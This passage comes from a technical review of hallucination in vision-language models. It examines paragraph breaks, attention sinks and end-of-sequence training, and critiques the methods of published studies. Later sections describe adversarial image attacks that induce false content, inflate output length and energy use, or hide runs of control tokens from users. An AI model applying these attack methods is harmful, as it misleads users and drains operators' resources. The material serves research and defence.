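Under greedy decoding, banning newlines leaves a description unchanged up to the point where the model would have written its first newline. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, 1,062 of the 5,000 descriptions already contained a false object by that point. With newlines banned, 1,931 of the completed descriptions contained one, so in the other 869 the first false object appeared later, without any break before it.

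Of the original descriptions, cut to the same length, 2,252 contained a false object, and 1,190 of those had none before the break. Preventing the break reduced that second number to 869, or by 27%. The same calculation gives a reduction of 19 to 31% for the other four models that often write breaks. The calculation assumes that Han and colleagues' "before" text ends at the first newline, which they suggest but don't state when describing the experiment.

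These figures are probably the best available estimate of how much the break itself contributed to false content in the models of 2023. At equal length, roughly a fifth to a third of the descriptions that included false objects after a break would not have included any without it. Most would have included them anyway, as expected if the model was running out of things to describe.

The break may also cause the share due to length, though, if it leads the model to write a second paragraph. Correcting for length removes that part of the effect and leaves only the difference in accuracy between two texts of the same length. For someone who just wants fewer false objects, the whole improvement counts, but ending the answer sooner would achieve much of it. Both methods may also lose true details, and Han and colleagues don't report how many real objects the shorter descriptions left out.

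### Asking for one paragraph

Han and colleagues also tried to avoid breaks by adding "in one paragraph" to the request. In LLaVA-1.5-7B under greedy decoding, this lowered CHAIR_s from 51.74% to 39.40%, almost as much as the ban did. Using both gave 39.38%, a difference of one description in 5,000, so the added phrase alone had apparently removed nearly all the breaks.

Correcting for length reverses this result. Original descriptions cut to the same length had a CHAIR_s of 36.16%, so the one-paragraph descriptions contained false objects more often. This was also true under sampling, where the rate was 45.32% for the one-paragraph descriptions and 41.82% for the shortened originals. Han and colleagues suspect that the changed request made the descriptions worse. A model that must fit everything into one paragraph might also reach its less certain objects sooner.

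Under greedy decoding, the request outperformed cutting by 2 to 6 points in BakLLaVA, MiniGPT-v2 and LLaVA-1.5-13B. But changing the wording of a prompt can affect much more than the layout of the answer, so this test gives weaker evidence about the effect of the break than the ban does.

### The case of InstructBLIP

For InstructBLIP, the ban made almost no difference. CHAIR_s under greedy decoding fell from 48.44% to 48.30%, a difference of seven descriptions out of 5,000. This fits the earlier estimate that the model seldom writes paragraph breaks, so the ban had few to prevent. It also shows that a model can put false objects into nearly half of its descriptions even when paragraph breaks contribute very little.

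Yet a forced break raised InstructBLIP's CHAIR_s by about 10 points. Inserting a break measures the effect of a break when one is present, whereas banning breaks measures the harm from those the model generates without intervention. InstructBLIP generates so few breaks that they do almost no harm.

The semantic shift argument could explain the insertion result if InstructBLIP learned from its training text that new subjects follow breaks, even though it rarely writes breaks in descriptions. But there are at least two other explanations. A newline in the middle of a description is unusual for this model, and any unusual token might disturb it. The break might also have made the model write a second paragraph where it would otherwise have stopped, and the extra text would then contain the errors that usually appear late in a description.

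Han and colleagues' beam search results don't show that banning newlines helps InstructBLIP. With beam search, which keeps several possible continuations and chooses among them, they report a CHAIR_s of 47.9% with the ban and 55.6% without it. They took the second figure from the paper on OPERA, another method against hallucination, instead of running that baseline themselves, so the gap may come from different photographs or settings.

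### The missing controls

The insertion experiment most needs a comparison with other insertions. One could insert "In addition," after the same full stops, or a token that means nothing there, such as a stray symbol. If "In addition," raised CHAIR as much as the break does, the cause would more likely be the demand for new content than the layout. If the stray symbol also raised it as much, the explanation might be that any interruption disturbs the model. If only the break raised CHAIR, the semantic shift argument would be much stronger.

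The comparison should also control for description length. Han and colleagues compared descriptions of equal length for the ban but not for the forced breaks, although length accounted for half or more of the ban's effect in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Recording the number of tokens and named objects in each description would take almost no extra work and would allow the same correction for the forced breaks.

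Nobody seems to have counted subject changes in the training data either, although the argument starts from them. A count would be feasible, since Li, Zhou and colleagues have already worked with image descriptions from LLaVA's instruction data. A program could count the objects shared by each pair of neighbouring sentences, then compare pairs separated by a break with pairs inside a paragraph. The pairs should come from similar positions in the descriptions, since later sentences may change the subject more often regardless of breaks.

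Even a clear difference would show only that the model could have learned the habit from this text. To test whether it did, one could fine-tune two copies of the same model, one on the original descriptions and one on descriptions with the breaks moved to random places. If the semantic shift argument is right, a forced break should cause less false content in the second copy.

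## Attention sinks at punctuation and breaks

The semantic shift argument explains errors after a paragraph break by what a model has learned to write there. Another possible explanation is that the model attends less to the image after the break. Language models tend to concentrate attention on a few tokens of little meaning, including full stops, commas and other separators. If the words after such a token depend heavily on it, they may depend less on the image. This could happen at any full stop, so it might also account for late errors in descriptions that contain no breaks.

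### Why attention collects on tokens of little meaning

An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than others although it contributes little to the meaning or the task. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, stress that both conditions must hold, because important tokens can also receive much attention. The best-known sink is the first token of the input. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, it often receives more attention than any other token in 98% of the attention heads, the parallel attention operations within each layer. Separators and image tokens that show plain background can also become sinks.

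The usual explanation for attention sinks is that attention weights must sum to one. Suppose a head responds to colour words, and the four earlier tokens include none. If all four score 0, each gets a weight of 0.25, and the head mixes in information from four irrelevant tokens. If the model has learned to give the first token a score of 5, that token takes 98% of the weight. As long as the first token contains little information, the head now adds almost nothing, which is the right result when there are no colour words. If one of the other tokens were a colour word with a score of 7, it would take 88% of the weight, and the first token, the sink, would keep 12%.

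Sinks are useful because surplus attention has to go somewhere, and they are a fairly harmless place for it. To save memory, some methods for processing long texts discard much of the stored information about earlier tokens but keep the sinks.

To identify sinks, Su and colleagues add up the attention that a token *j* receives from all *L* tokens in the sequence and compare the sum with the average:

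Â_j = Σ_i A_ij, and *j* is a sink if Â_j > τ × mean(Â).

Each token distributes one unit of attention in total, so tokens receive one unit on average. The survey gives an example threshold τ of 1,000. Taken literally, that would rule out sinks in most of the image descriptions discussed here, because a token can receive at most one unit from each of the others, and LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 image tokens and writes about a hundred words. Researchers who study hallucination use looser criteria, so the sinks they report may be much weaker than the one at the first token.

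### From the sink to a false statement

In *OPERA*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) connected these tokens with hallucination in image descriptions. They plotted the attention weights as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each earlier token it can attend to. In some columns, often those for full stops or quotation marks, nearly all later tokens gave high weights. Many false statements began within ten tokens after one of these high-weight tokens.

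They explain the sink as a summary. Earlier research on text-only models had found that information gathers at a few "anchor" tokens in the early layers, and that later layers use these tokens to predict the next word. A single token can't hold everything in a photograph, so the summary loses detail. The words that follow still attend to this nearby summary and neglect the image tokens, which are far back at the start of the sequence. The model then fills the gaps with whatever usually goes with the words it has already written. For example, it may add cars after mentioning a road.

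This hypothesis requires a sink that holds a summary, rather than one that only absorbs surplus attention. A weight of 0.4 on a summary would strongly influence the next word, while the same weight on a nearly empty token adds almost nothing, though it leaves less weight for the image. Attention weights alone can't distinguish these cases.

Wang and colleagues later found some support for the summary hypothesis. In the middle layers of the models they tested, the internal representations of sinks resembled the average of the image and prompt tokens more than those of other output tokens did. Sinks in descriptions therefore seem to carry some information about the input, but the result doesn't show which details they lose or whether the loss causes errors.

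Huang and colleagues also split descriptions of 5,000 MS-COCO photographs at the sinks and scored each part for hallucination with CHAIR. The scores rose from each part to the next, which they take as evidence that more sinks lead to more hallucination. But parts with more sinks before them also come later in the description, where hallucinated objects are more common anyway. Separating the effect of sinks from that of position would require comparing passages at the same position with different numbers of sinks before them.

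### Penalising sinks during decoding

The countermeasure, also called OPERA, works during beam search. For each candidate answer, it multiplies the attention weights among the most recently written tokens by 50, then scores each token by multiplying together the scaled weights it receives from later tokens. If five later tokens each give a full stop a weight of 0.05 and an ordinary word a weight of 0.01, the full stop scores 2.5⁵, or about 98, and the word scores 0.5⁵, or about 0.03. The highest score becomes a penalty that makes the candidate less likely to be chosen.

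A sink becomes visible only after the model has generated several more tokens, and by then it may already have written something false. So if the same token keeps getting the highest score, the software returns to that token and picks a different word to follow it.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on 500 photographs and four models from 2023, all with 7 billion parameters. CHAIR_s comes first and CHAIR_i after the slash, in per cent:

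| Model | Greedy decoding | Beam search | OPERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 58.8 / 23.7 | 55.6 / 15.8 | 46.4 / 14.2 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 31.8 / 9.9 | 30.6 / 9.5 | 26.2 / 9.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 45.0 / 14.7 | 48.8 / 13.9 | 44.6 / 12.8 |
| Shikra | 55.8 / 15.4 | 50.4 / 13.3 | 36.2 / 12.1 |

The improvement was large for Shikra and InstructBLIP. For LLaVA-1.5, OPERA did better than beam search but only slightly better than greedy decoding, putting a false object into 223 of the 500 descriptions compared with 225. In Shikra, CHAIR_s fell by 14 points and CHAIR_i by only about one, a pattern that shorter descriptions could also produce. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues noticed that OPERA slightly shortened the answers, which they attribute to the answers containing less false content.

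OPERA may also suppress paragraph breaks. In one printed example, LLaVA-1.5 described two street signs, then began a new paragraph with "In addition to the street signs" and added two traffic lights. With OPERA, it wrote one paragraph and didn't mention traffic lights. The break disappeared in at least one other example. A few examples can't show how often this happens, but some of OPERA's benefit may come from preventing the second paragraph.

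### Similarity to the image before and after a sink

Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the training captions, which end with summaries and associations. They used CLIPScore to measure how closely each sentence matched the image. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, converts the image and the sentence into vectors, and the score is the cosine similarity between them. In two widely used training sets, LLaVA-Instruct-150k and ALLaVA-4V, the score fell markedly after the first few sentences. GPT-4 had written the LLaVA set from captions and object coordinates. One description in that set begins with children working on laptops in a classroom and ends with a remark about the modern learning environment.

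InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 showed the same decline in their own descriptions under greedy decoding, beam search and sampling. Wang and colleagues used the attention weights to locate the sinks and found that the average score was lower after the sink than before it. They believe that the sink separates the two parts of the model's answer and that the model uses it as a nearby summary when generating the second part.

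However, a score that falls throughout a description will be lower after almost any point in the middle. Wang and colleagues don't compare the sinks with ordinary tokens at similar positions, so the drop isn't evidence that the sink caused anything. A low score also doesn't mean a sentence is false. A closing remark about a scene's mood may have little to do with any visible object and still be reasonable.

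Up to 73.5% of the sinks in LLaVA-1.5's answers were non-content tokens, such as punctuation marks and articles, but these tokens are also common in ordinary English. Wang and colleagues print a LLaVA-1.5 description of a clock tower in which punctuation and function words (articles, prepositions, pronouns, conjunctions and forms of "to be") make up 42 of the 74 words and marks, or 57%. Non-content tokens therefore seem to be overrepresented among sinks, but by less than the 73.5% figure alone suggests.

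If the model forms a sink because it is about to change from description to association, the sink is partly a symptom of that change, much as in the semantic shift argument. Removing the sink might then not prevent the errors.

### Images that provoke sinks

Deliberately creating sinks in an experiment could provide better evidence about causes. *Mirage in the Eyes* presents an attack that makes small changes to an image to make an open model form stronger sinks when describing it. The changes increase the attention that later words give to one token of the answer and make that token's internal representation more similar to the average of the input. The attacker doesn't have to choose a false statement in advance.

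No pixel value could change by more than 2, 5 or 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The researchers tested InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and Shikra, and two commercial models from 2024, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4 compared each sentence with detailed annotations of the picture and marked which sentences and words were hallucinated.

The three most prominent results come from different settings. All of them used beam search, and apparently a maximum pixel change of 5:

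| Published figure | Altered images made with | Model tested | Measure | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75.74% | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | hallucinated words | 71.68% | 75.74% |
| 10.90% | LLaVA-1.5 | Shikra | hallucinated sentences | 52.95% | 63.85% |
| 12.74% | LLaVA-1.5 | Shikra | hallucinated words | 53.16% | 65.90% |

The 75.74% is LLaVA-1.5's total share of hallucinated words, which the attack raised by about four percentage points. The other two figures are increases in percentage points, measured on images made with one model and shown to another. For LLaVA-1.5, the decoding method mattered far more than the attack, since the share on the original images was 71.7% with beam search and 48.1% with greedy decoding.

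With beam search, random noise of the same size raised the share of hallucinated words in InstructBLIP by as much as 5.3 points, nearly as much as the attack's best result of 5.9. In other settings noise lowered the share, so differences of a few points may mean little. The results with greedy decoding are more convincing, because the attack raised the share by up to 7.7 points in LLaVA-1.5 and 10.4 in Shikra, while noise never raised it by more than 1.7 in either.

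The attack barely changed the length of descriptions. Under greedy decoding and the largest pixel changes, LLaVA-1.5 wrote 90.8 words per description instead of 90.3, but hallucinated 50 of those words instead of 43. The extra errors therefore can't be due to extra length. The similar length also makes the attack harder to notice than one that delays the end of the answer.

Two human experts checked some of the results and found smaller increases than GPT-4's evaluation did. For LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding and the largest pixel changes, hallucinated words rose by 5.6 points in the experts' evaluation and 7.7 in GPT-4's. For MiniGPT-4, the increases were 2.8 and 3.4 points, respectively. In the two commercial models, GPT-4's evaluation found increases of 3.4 and 5.3 points. Random noise produced increases of that size in some tests of the open models, so the commercial results are weaker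 evidence.

### Whether the attack works through sinks

The altered images made some models less accurate, but the sinks may not be the reason. Changing pixels to create sinks can also make the picture harder for the model to recognize. In a test that requires short answers to questions about images, altering pixel values by up to 8 levels lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 60.0% to 52.3%. Answers that short contain little text after a full stop or comma for a sink there to distort.

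Wang and colleagues also stopped each answer just before a sink appeared. With original images, this cut InstructBLIP's descriptions from 103 words to 47 and the share of hallucinated words from 77.3% to 52.6%. MiniGPT-4's descriptions shrank by more than a third, but their share of hallucinated words fell only from 56.0% to 53.7%. Stopping at any similar point might have helped, a weakness these comparisons share with others between early and late text.

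With altered images, InstructBLIP's share of hallucinated words rose to 70.0%, even though the software was supposed to stop the model before any sink. If the software worked as intended, a sink in the answer can't have caused those errors. The software may have missed some sinks, or the altered pixels may have misled the model in another way.

OPERA didn't protect the models either. When MiniGPT-4 used it, altered images raised the share of hallucinated words by up to 18 points, from 45.8% to 63.8%. Without OPERA, the largest rise with images made for MiniGPT-4 was about 7 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that OPERA detects only sinks that occur naturally. But penalising sinks should have weakened an attack that depends on them, and the attack had a larger effect with OPERA than without it.

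A better control would be a second set of images, optimised just as carefully to change the model's internal activity but without creating sinks. Random noise matches the size of the pixel changes, but it isn't optimised to affect the model. If only the images that create sinks increased hallucination, the evidence that sinks cause it would be much stronger.

### Using sinks as checkpoints

*SAGE* (Shukla and Kira, 2026) uses punctuation as a cue to check whether the model's description still matches the image. Its fixed list of sinks consists of common punctuation marks and the words "and", "or", "but", "so" and "yet". Whenever the model writes one of these, SAGE takes the nouns and adjectives written since the previous one and compares two maps of the image. One shows where the model's attention is at that moment. The other, made with Grad-CAM, shows which areas most influenced the model's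 choice of those nouns and adjectives.

The software then divides the area where the maps overlap by the total area they cover. If the result is above 0.5, the software concentrates attention further on the same parts of the image, and if the result is lower, it spreads attention more widely. The main text and the appendix give the two strength settings in opposite order, so anyone reimplementing the method should check the order. The extra work lengthens decoding by 10.8% on average.

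The method did well in tests on LLaVA-1.5, Shikra, MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and the newer Qwen2-VL-7B (2024). On MS-COCO, CHAIR_s for LLaVA-1.5 was 21.3% with SAGE, compared with 25.7% with the best rival method. Shukla and Kira report an average relative improvement of 10.65% on MS-COCO and 7.19% on AMBER, which also measures how many of the real objects a description mentions. Both averages compare SAGE with the best rival on each measure, not with the unmodified models.

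The published averages also include some losses as gains. On MS-COCO, SAGE did slightly worse than the best rival on one of two measures for MiniGPT-4 and both for Qwen2-VL-7B. Subtracting these differences instead of adding them lowers the average gain to about 7.6%. On AMBER, two losses in the coverage of real objects were also added as gains, and one gain appears too small. Recalculating from the published scores gives an average of about 6.1%. SAGE is still ahead overall, but on the newest of the five models it lost to a rival on three of four measures.

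Another test suggests that intervening at sinks is not enough. Without Grad-CAM, the software still adjusted attention at the same tokens, but LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_s was 47.4% instead of 21.3%. Most of the benefit seems to depend on identifying which parts of the image support the words, which would be useful even if sinks had nothing to do with hallucination.

### Do errors follow sinks?

Shukla and Kira chose these checkpoints because, in their analysis of MS-COCO and HalluBench, 88.4% of hallucination errors occurred within five decoding steps after a sink. They call this a strong correlation but don't report what share of all tokens, or of correctly named objects, falls within the same five steps.

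Punctuation and conjunctions are so common that a high share of all tokens could fall within five steps after a sink by chance. If a sink occurs every *n* tokens and *n* is at least five, that share is 5/*n*, which is 62.5% with a sink every eight tokens and 83% with one every six.

The clock tower description shows that such spacing is realistic. It has nine sinks from SAGE's list among its 74 words and marks, or about one in eight. In all, 39 of the 74 fall within five steps after a sink. The first sentence contains no sink before its full stop, and if it is left out, the share is 39 of 60, or 65%. (Models sometimes split a word into several tokens, which would lower these shares somewhat.)

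A comparison with all tokens still isn't quite fair, because hallucinated objects are usually nouns, and nouns have typical places in a sentence. In the street-corner example, "In addition to the street signs, there are two traffic lights" puts the last word five words after the comma. After its first sentence, the clock tower description mentions objects nine times, naming a clock, a tower, brick, sky, trees and greenery. Six of the nine mentions (67%) fall within the window, close to the 65% for all tokens after that sentence. One short description can't establish a general rate, but it shows how ordinary grammar could put most object names, real or hallucinated, soon after a sink.

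If chance alone would put 62.5% of errors in the window, a true rate of 88.4% would make a token inside the window about 4.6 times as likely to be an error as one outside it. That ratio would fall to about 3.8 if the chance rate were 67%, and to about one and a half if it were 83%. If 88% of correctly named objects also fell in the window, a sink would not help predict errors.

In the test closest to a control, the software adjusted attention every ten tokens instead of at sinks. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR_s was then 39.4%, much worse than the 21.3% with SAGE, and the other four models also did worse. This supports intervening at punctuation. But sinks may occur more often than every ten tokens, which would give SAGE more chances to correct the model. Punctuation also marks the end of a phrase, which makes it a convenient place to check the phrase's content. The test therefore doesn't show that errors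 are unusually common after sinks.

Another problem is that SAGE's list labels every comma as a sink, whether or not later tokens attend to it, so the 88.4% is a statistic about punctuation and conjunctions. Connecting it with attention would require checking whether more errors follow commas that receive much attention than commas that receive little.

### Sinks and the paragraph break

Attention sinks could explain the paragraph-break results, but no one has shown that they do. Su and colleagues include strong delimiters among the usual sinks, so a paragraph break may well be one. However, SAGE's list doesn't include the newline, and neither Huang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report how much attention paragraph breaks receive. Han and colleagues didn't measure attention in their experiments forcing and banning the breaks.

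The forced breaks always came directly after a full stop, which is itself a common sink, so the description without the break already had a possible sink in almost the same place. If sinks explain the additional errors, the break must attract more attention than the full stop or hold a worse summary. Both are possible and could be measured in an open model.

When Han and colleagues banned newlines, most of the late errors remained. This could be because sinks at full stops and commas, which the ban left in place, also cause errors, or because the model was running out of things to describe. The result doesn't favour either explanation.

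A more direct test would leave the forced break in the text but stop later tokens from attending to it. The first word of the new paragraph would need separate treatment, because the model predicts it from the break's position. If false content then became rarer, while the description's length and the sentences before the break stayed the same, attention to the break would be a likely cause. If nothing changed, a learned tendency to introduce something new after a break would be more plausible. The test would also need a control that blocks attention to an ordinary token nearby, since blocking attention to any token might change the answer.

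Even a positive result wouldn't justify removing sinks everywhere, because the surplus attention would have to go to other tokens. Some recent models use gated attention, which can reduce a head's output directly and so makes sinks less necessary. If sinks are an important cause of the errors after a paragraph break, these models should be less sensitive to such breaks than otherwise similar models without gating.

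## Delaying the end-of-sequence token

When vision-language models describe objects that are not in an image, they mostly do so late in the description. The number of such objects therefore depends partly on when the model produces the end-of-sequence token, which ends its answer. Training on very detailed captions or making small changes to an image's pixels can make this token less likely, and the model may then keep writing after it has described everything it can recognise. Some attackers instead delay the token to make answers slow and expensive to produce.

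### How a model decides to stop

The model can write the end-of-sequence token at any step, but the token normally becomes likely only after a full stop, where the model could also start another sentence or insert a paragraph break. If the model never writes the token, the software ends the answer at a preset maximum length.

Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, investigated what this choice depends on in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They gave the model descriptions from its training data and recorded the token's probability after each full stop. The probability rose as the description went on. The model might simply have learned how long descriptions usually are, so they also changed the input while keeping every position in the text the same:

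| Change | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|
| Noise over the image, leaving less to recognise | rose |
| A random second image joined to the first | fell |
| The image replaced with a random one | fell |
| The first 30 tokens of the description hidden | fell |

So the model was more likely to stop when the text covered more of what it could recognise. This fits Zheng and colleagues' explanation that false objects appear when a model runs out of things to describe.

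A second analysis measured how strongly each earlier token influenced the next one, by multiplying each attention weight by the sensitivity of the model's loss to that weight. The current sentence mattered about as much as all the previous sentences together for an ordinary word near the end of a description, but the previous sentences mattered far more for the end-of-sequence token. Information from each sentence gathered at its full stop in the early layers and passed from there to the next token in later layers, which supports the idea that sinks at punctuation hold summaries.

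Yue and colleagues conclude that the model compares its text with the image and could therefore stop before naming objects that aren't there. Their tests show that the image affects the stopping decision, but not that the model is most likely to stop just before any further objects it named would probably be absent from the image.

### What detailed captions teach

LLaVA's detailed training captions, which GPT-4 wrote from annotations, can mention things too small or unclear for the model to recognise. Training on such captions teaches the model to name objects without visual evidence and to keep generating text instead of ending the caption.

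Ordinary training raises the probability of whichever token comes next in the caption. Suppose that after a full stop the model gives the end-of-sequence token 40%, the word "The" 30% and all other tokens 30%, and the caption continues with "The". Training then raises the score of "The" and lowers the others, each in proportion to its probability, so the end-of-sequence token's score falls the most. If the model had already described everything it could recognise, stopping would have been right, but training has made stopping less likely.

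While training the original LLaVA-7B, Yue and colleagues found that the end-of-sequence token became less likely even at the true ends of captions. They saw no such decline when they gave the finished LLaVA-1.5-7B further ordinary training on detailed captions, so the effect may be limited to the initial training.

They also tested the explanation by removing training examples. Using an already trained model, they gave each example a harm score,

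harm = −Σ log(1 − p_EOS) + log(p_EOS at the end),

where p_EOS is the probability of the end-of-sequence token and the sum covers every position where the caption continues. A probability of 50% in the middle of a caption adds 0.69 to the score, and one of 5% adds only 0.05. Examples score high if they often continue where the model would stop and teach it little about stopping at the end. They then trained LLaVA-7B on different selections:

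| Examples removed | Average training length | Average output length | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178.3 | 57.8 | 35.4% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Most harmful 20% | 168.2 | 45.5 | 27.0% | 10.6% | 58.9% |
| Random 20% | 178.2 | 68.9 | 35.5% | 11.8% | 61.9% |
| Least harmful 20% | 176.8 | 100.6 | 46.6% | 18.9% | 68.6% |

Removing the least harmful examples made the model's descriptions 74% longer, although the average length of the training examples hardly changed. The model therefore learned more than the average length of its training examples. But removing random examples also lengthened the output by 11, so single training runs vary a good deal. Removing the most harmful 10% left CHAIR_s unchanged, and removing 30% helped less than removing 20%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

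### Training the stopping decision

Yue and colleagues' other method keeps all the examples and changes the training. Wherever the caption continues, they leave the end-of-sequence token out of the calculation:

p(y) = exp(z_y) / Σ exp(z_j), summed over all tokens except the end-of-sequence token,

where z_y is the score of the caption's next token. In the example above, "The" would count as having a probability of 30/60, or 50%, and training would no longer lower the end-of-sequence token's score. Where the caption ends, training works as usual and makes the token more likely.

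They gave four models a single further round of this training and tested them on 500 MS-COCO photographs:

| Model | Length | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 100.6 → 76.2 | 50.0% → 36.8% | 15.4% → 11.3% | 77.1% → 74.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 100.9 → 85.1 | 47.2% → 36.8% | 13.0% → 11.4% | 77.3% → 75.3% |
| MiniGPT-v2 | 87.2 → 62.2 | 38.0% → 27.0% | 11.1% → 9.8% | 66.3% → 66.6% |
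| LLaVA-7B | 57.8 → 39.9 | 35.4% → 27.0% | 13.8% → 13.2% | 64.8% → 57.1% |

The first model trained on all 150,000 examples, and the others trained on 23,000 detailed descriptions. Further training of LLaVA-1.5-7B with the ordinary method left its hallucination rate about the same, so the improvement came from the changed calculation.

The new training pushes the end-of-sequence token in only one direction, so the models might just stop sooner everywhere. That seems to be most of what happened in LLaVA-7B, where CHAIR_i barely changed and the model mentioned considerably fewer real objects. LLaVA-1.5-7B was more selective. It stopped naming 263 false objects and 104 real ones.

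Cutting off the end of a description would also remove many false objects. Yue and colleagues compared their method with this approach and with a length penalty during decoding. Each alternative either removed fewer false objects or lost more real ones, which suggests that the retrained model chooses better stopping points.

The retrained model may also have avoided paragraph breaks. In four of the six printed examples from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the original model wrote a second paragraph, while the retrained one stopped after the first. These few selected examples aren't enough to estimate a rate, but they suggest that training a model to stop and banning newlines may prevent some of the same text. Retraining didn't improve answers to yes-or-no questions, where there is little text to shorten.

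### Images that postpone the end

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing High Energy-Latency of Large Vision-Language Models with Verbose Images*, altered images to make answers as long as possible. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Over 1,000 rounds of adjustment, they lowered the average probability of the end-of-sequence token,

L = (1/N) Σ p_i(EOS),

where N is the number of tokens in the answer. They also made the model's choice of each token less certain and its internal representations of the tokens more varied, because a model that keeps writing the same words tends to reach the same ending.

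The test used 1,000 photographs from MS-COCO and 1,000 from ImageNet, with answers capped at 512 tokens. The average answer across the four models became 7.87 times as long on MS-COCO and 8.56 times as long on ImageNet, but the models reacted very differently. On MS-COCO, average answer length rose from 10 tokens to 319 for BLIP, from 9 to 227 for BLIP-2, from 45 to 321 for MiniGPT-4 and from 64 to 140 for InstructBLIP. Random noise of the same magnitude had almost no effect.

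The attacker doesn't always need access to the target model. MiniGPT-4 generated between 229 and 297 tokens on average when given MS-COCO images made for the other three models. But making an image for BLIP-2 took about 67,000 joules, and each use of it consumed only about 305 joules more than the original image. An attacker would have to use the image about 220 times before the extra energy equalled the energy used to make it.

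### Longer answers and false objects

Longer answers raise CHAIR_s even if each object mention is no more likely to be false. If each mention had a 3% chance of being false, 14% of descriptions with 5 mentions would contain at least one false object, compared with 46% of those with 20. CHAIR_i would stay at about 3% in both cases, so a rise in CHAIR_i would show that individual mentions had become less reliable.

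With the altered images they had, as Gao and colleagues' results for MS-COCO show:

| Model | CHAIR_s, original | CHAIR_s, altered | CHAIR_i, original | CHAIR_i, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 12.77% | 84.22% | 11.41% | 79.93% |
| BLIP-2 | 10.99% | 35.02% | 12.03% | 52.30% |
| InstructBLIP | 38.04% | 75.46% | 23.66% | 55.56% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 19.61% | 52.01% | 19.42% | 46.65% |

The share of false mentions rose to between 2.3 and 7 times its original value, which arithmetic can't explain. BLIP-2's altered results look odd, because over half the mentions were false but only about a third of the descriptions contained a false object. The likely reason is that some altered images failed to lengthen the answer, so a minority of very long descriptions supplied most of the mentions. (An image-segmentation model, not human annotators, determined which objects were present, so the values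 aren't comparable with other CHAIR results.)

These results don't show that delaying the end-of-sequence token caused the false content. The attack also made word choice less certain, which could produce errors in an answer of any length. In BLIP-2, that part of the attack alone produced longer answers (140 tokens) than lowering the token's probability alone (119 tokens). Gao and colleagues don't report CHAIR for the separate parts. Some of the output was also barely coherent. Given an altered photograph of a cat watching television, BLIP wrote about bears, laptops and pizzas.

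The increase in CHAIR_i didn't closely follow the increase in length either. It was about the same in InstructBLIP, whose answers roughly doubled, as in MiniGPT-4, whose answers became seven times as long. A cleaner experiment would leave the image unchanged and ban the end-of-sequence token for a fixed number of steps, as Han and colleagues banned the newline. Any additional false objects would then come from the forced continuation.

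### A long answer the user doesn't see

A user can easily notice when a verbose image makes an answer too long. In *Hidden Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead altered images so that the model answers normally and then writes the same control token over and over. Chat software usually removes control tokens before displaying an answer, so the user notices only a delay.

The attack aims to make the answer begin with what the model would have written about the original image, make the next 1,024 tokens all the chosen control token, and keep the end-of-sequence token unlikely throughout. GPT-4o wrote 60 questions for each of ten MS-COCO photographs. The researchers used 40 to make the altered image and the other 20 to test it, because an attacker who posts an image online can't know what people will ask about it. The maximum length was 2,048 tokens.

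| Model | Tokens, original | Tokens, altered | Visible tokens, altered | Rating, original | Rating, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80 | 1,715 | 165 | 4.72 | 4.69 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 324 | 1,831 | 468 | 4.67 | 4.29 |
| Gemma3-4B | 212 | 1,495 | 298 | 4.09 | 3.68 |

The ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, average GPT-4.1-mini's scores for correctness, clarity and writing quality. The altered results for Qwen2.5-VL average over seven control tokens, one that opens a turn in the chat template and six that mark objects or regions in an image. All seven worked, so the weakness isn't confined to one token.

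The attack multiplied the resources Qwen2.5-VL needed to generate an answer but barely changed the answer's rating. The other two models' visible answers became noticeably worse. For Qwen2.5-VL, the rating doesn't rule out additional hallucination, because two of the rating's three parts concern the writing. The visible answers were also twice as long as before, and Zhang and colleagues didn't measure hallucination with CHAIR.

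The attack requires full access to the target model. None of five other models, including the 3B and 32B versions of Qwen2.5-VL, reached the maximum length when given images made for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The results in the table come from pixel changes of up to 64 on the 255-point scale, eight times the limit for verbose images. With a limit of 8, no answer from Qwen2.5-VL reached the maximum length.

### Countermeasures and their costs

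The simplest protection is a lower maximum output length. Given verbose images, BLIP-2 wrote 418 tokens on average when the maximum was 1,024 and 62 when it was 128. Computation falls roughly in proportion, but 62 tokens is still nearly eight times the length of a normal answer. Gao and colleagues consider a strict limit impractical because users' needs differ. For example, MiniGPT-4 used 10 tokens to describe a picture in one sentence and 223 to describe it in detail.

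A token limit also removes true details, as the earlier comparison of 64-token and 512-token limits showed. It would do little against Wang and colleagues' attention-sink attack, which adds false content without lengthening the answer.

Training the stopping decision doesn't slow the model down, and a further round on the 23,000 descriptions took less than one GPU-hour for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The drop in coverage of real objects ranged from none in MiniGPT-v2 to nearly 8 percentage points in LLaVA-7B. When Yue and colleagues used their method from the start of LLaVA-7B's instruction training, coverage fell from 64.8% to 55.9%. In *Bridging the Visual Gap*, Yanuka, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2024) instead adapt the captions to what a model already knows and can recognise, and report fewer hallucinations with little loss of detail in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Yue and colleagues tested only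 unaltered photographs, and an attacker with access to a retrained model could make new adversarial images for it.

Runs of control tokens should be much easier to stop. The software could count them before removing them and end the answer after, say, ten in a row. For Qwen2.5-VL, this would cut the average answer from 1,715 tokens to about 175 without removing any visible text. An attacker could respond by alternating control tokens with ordinary words, but those words would be visible. Applications that use control tokens to mark regions of an image would need a rule that allows for this use.

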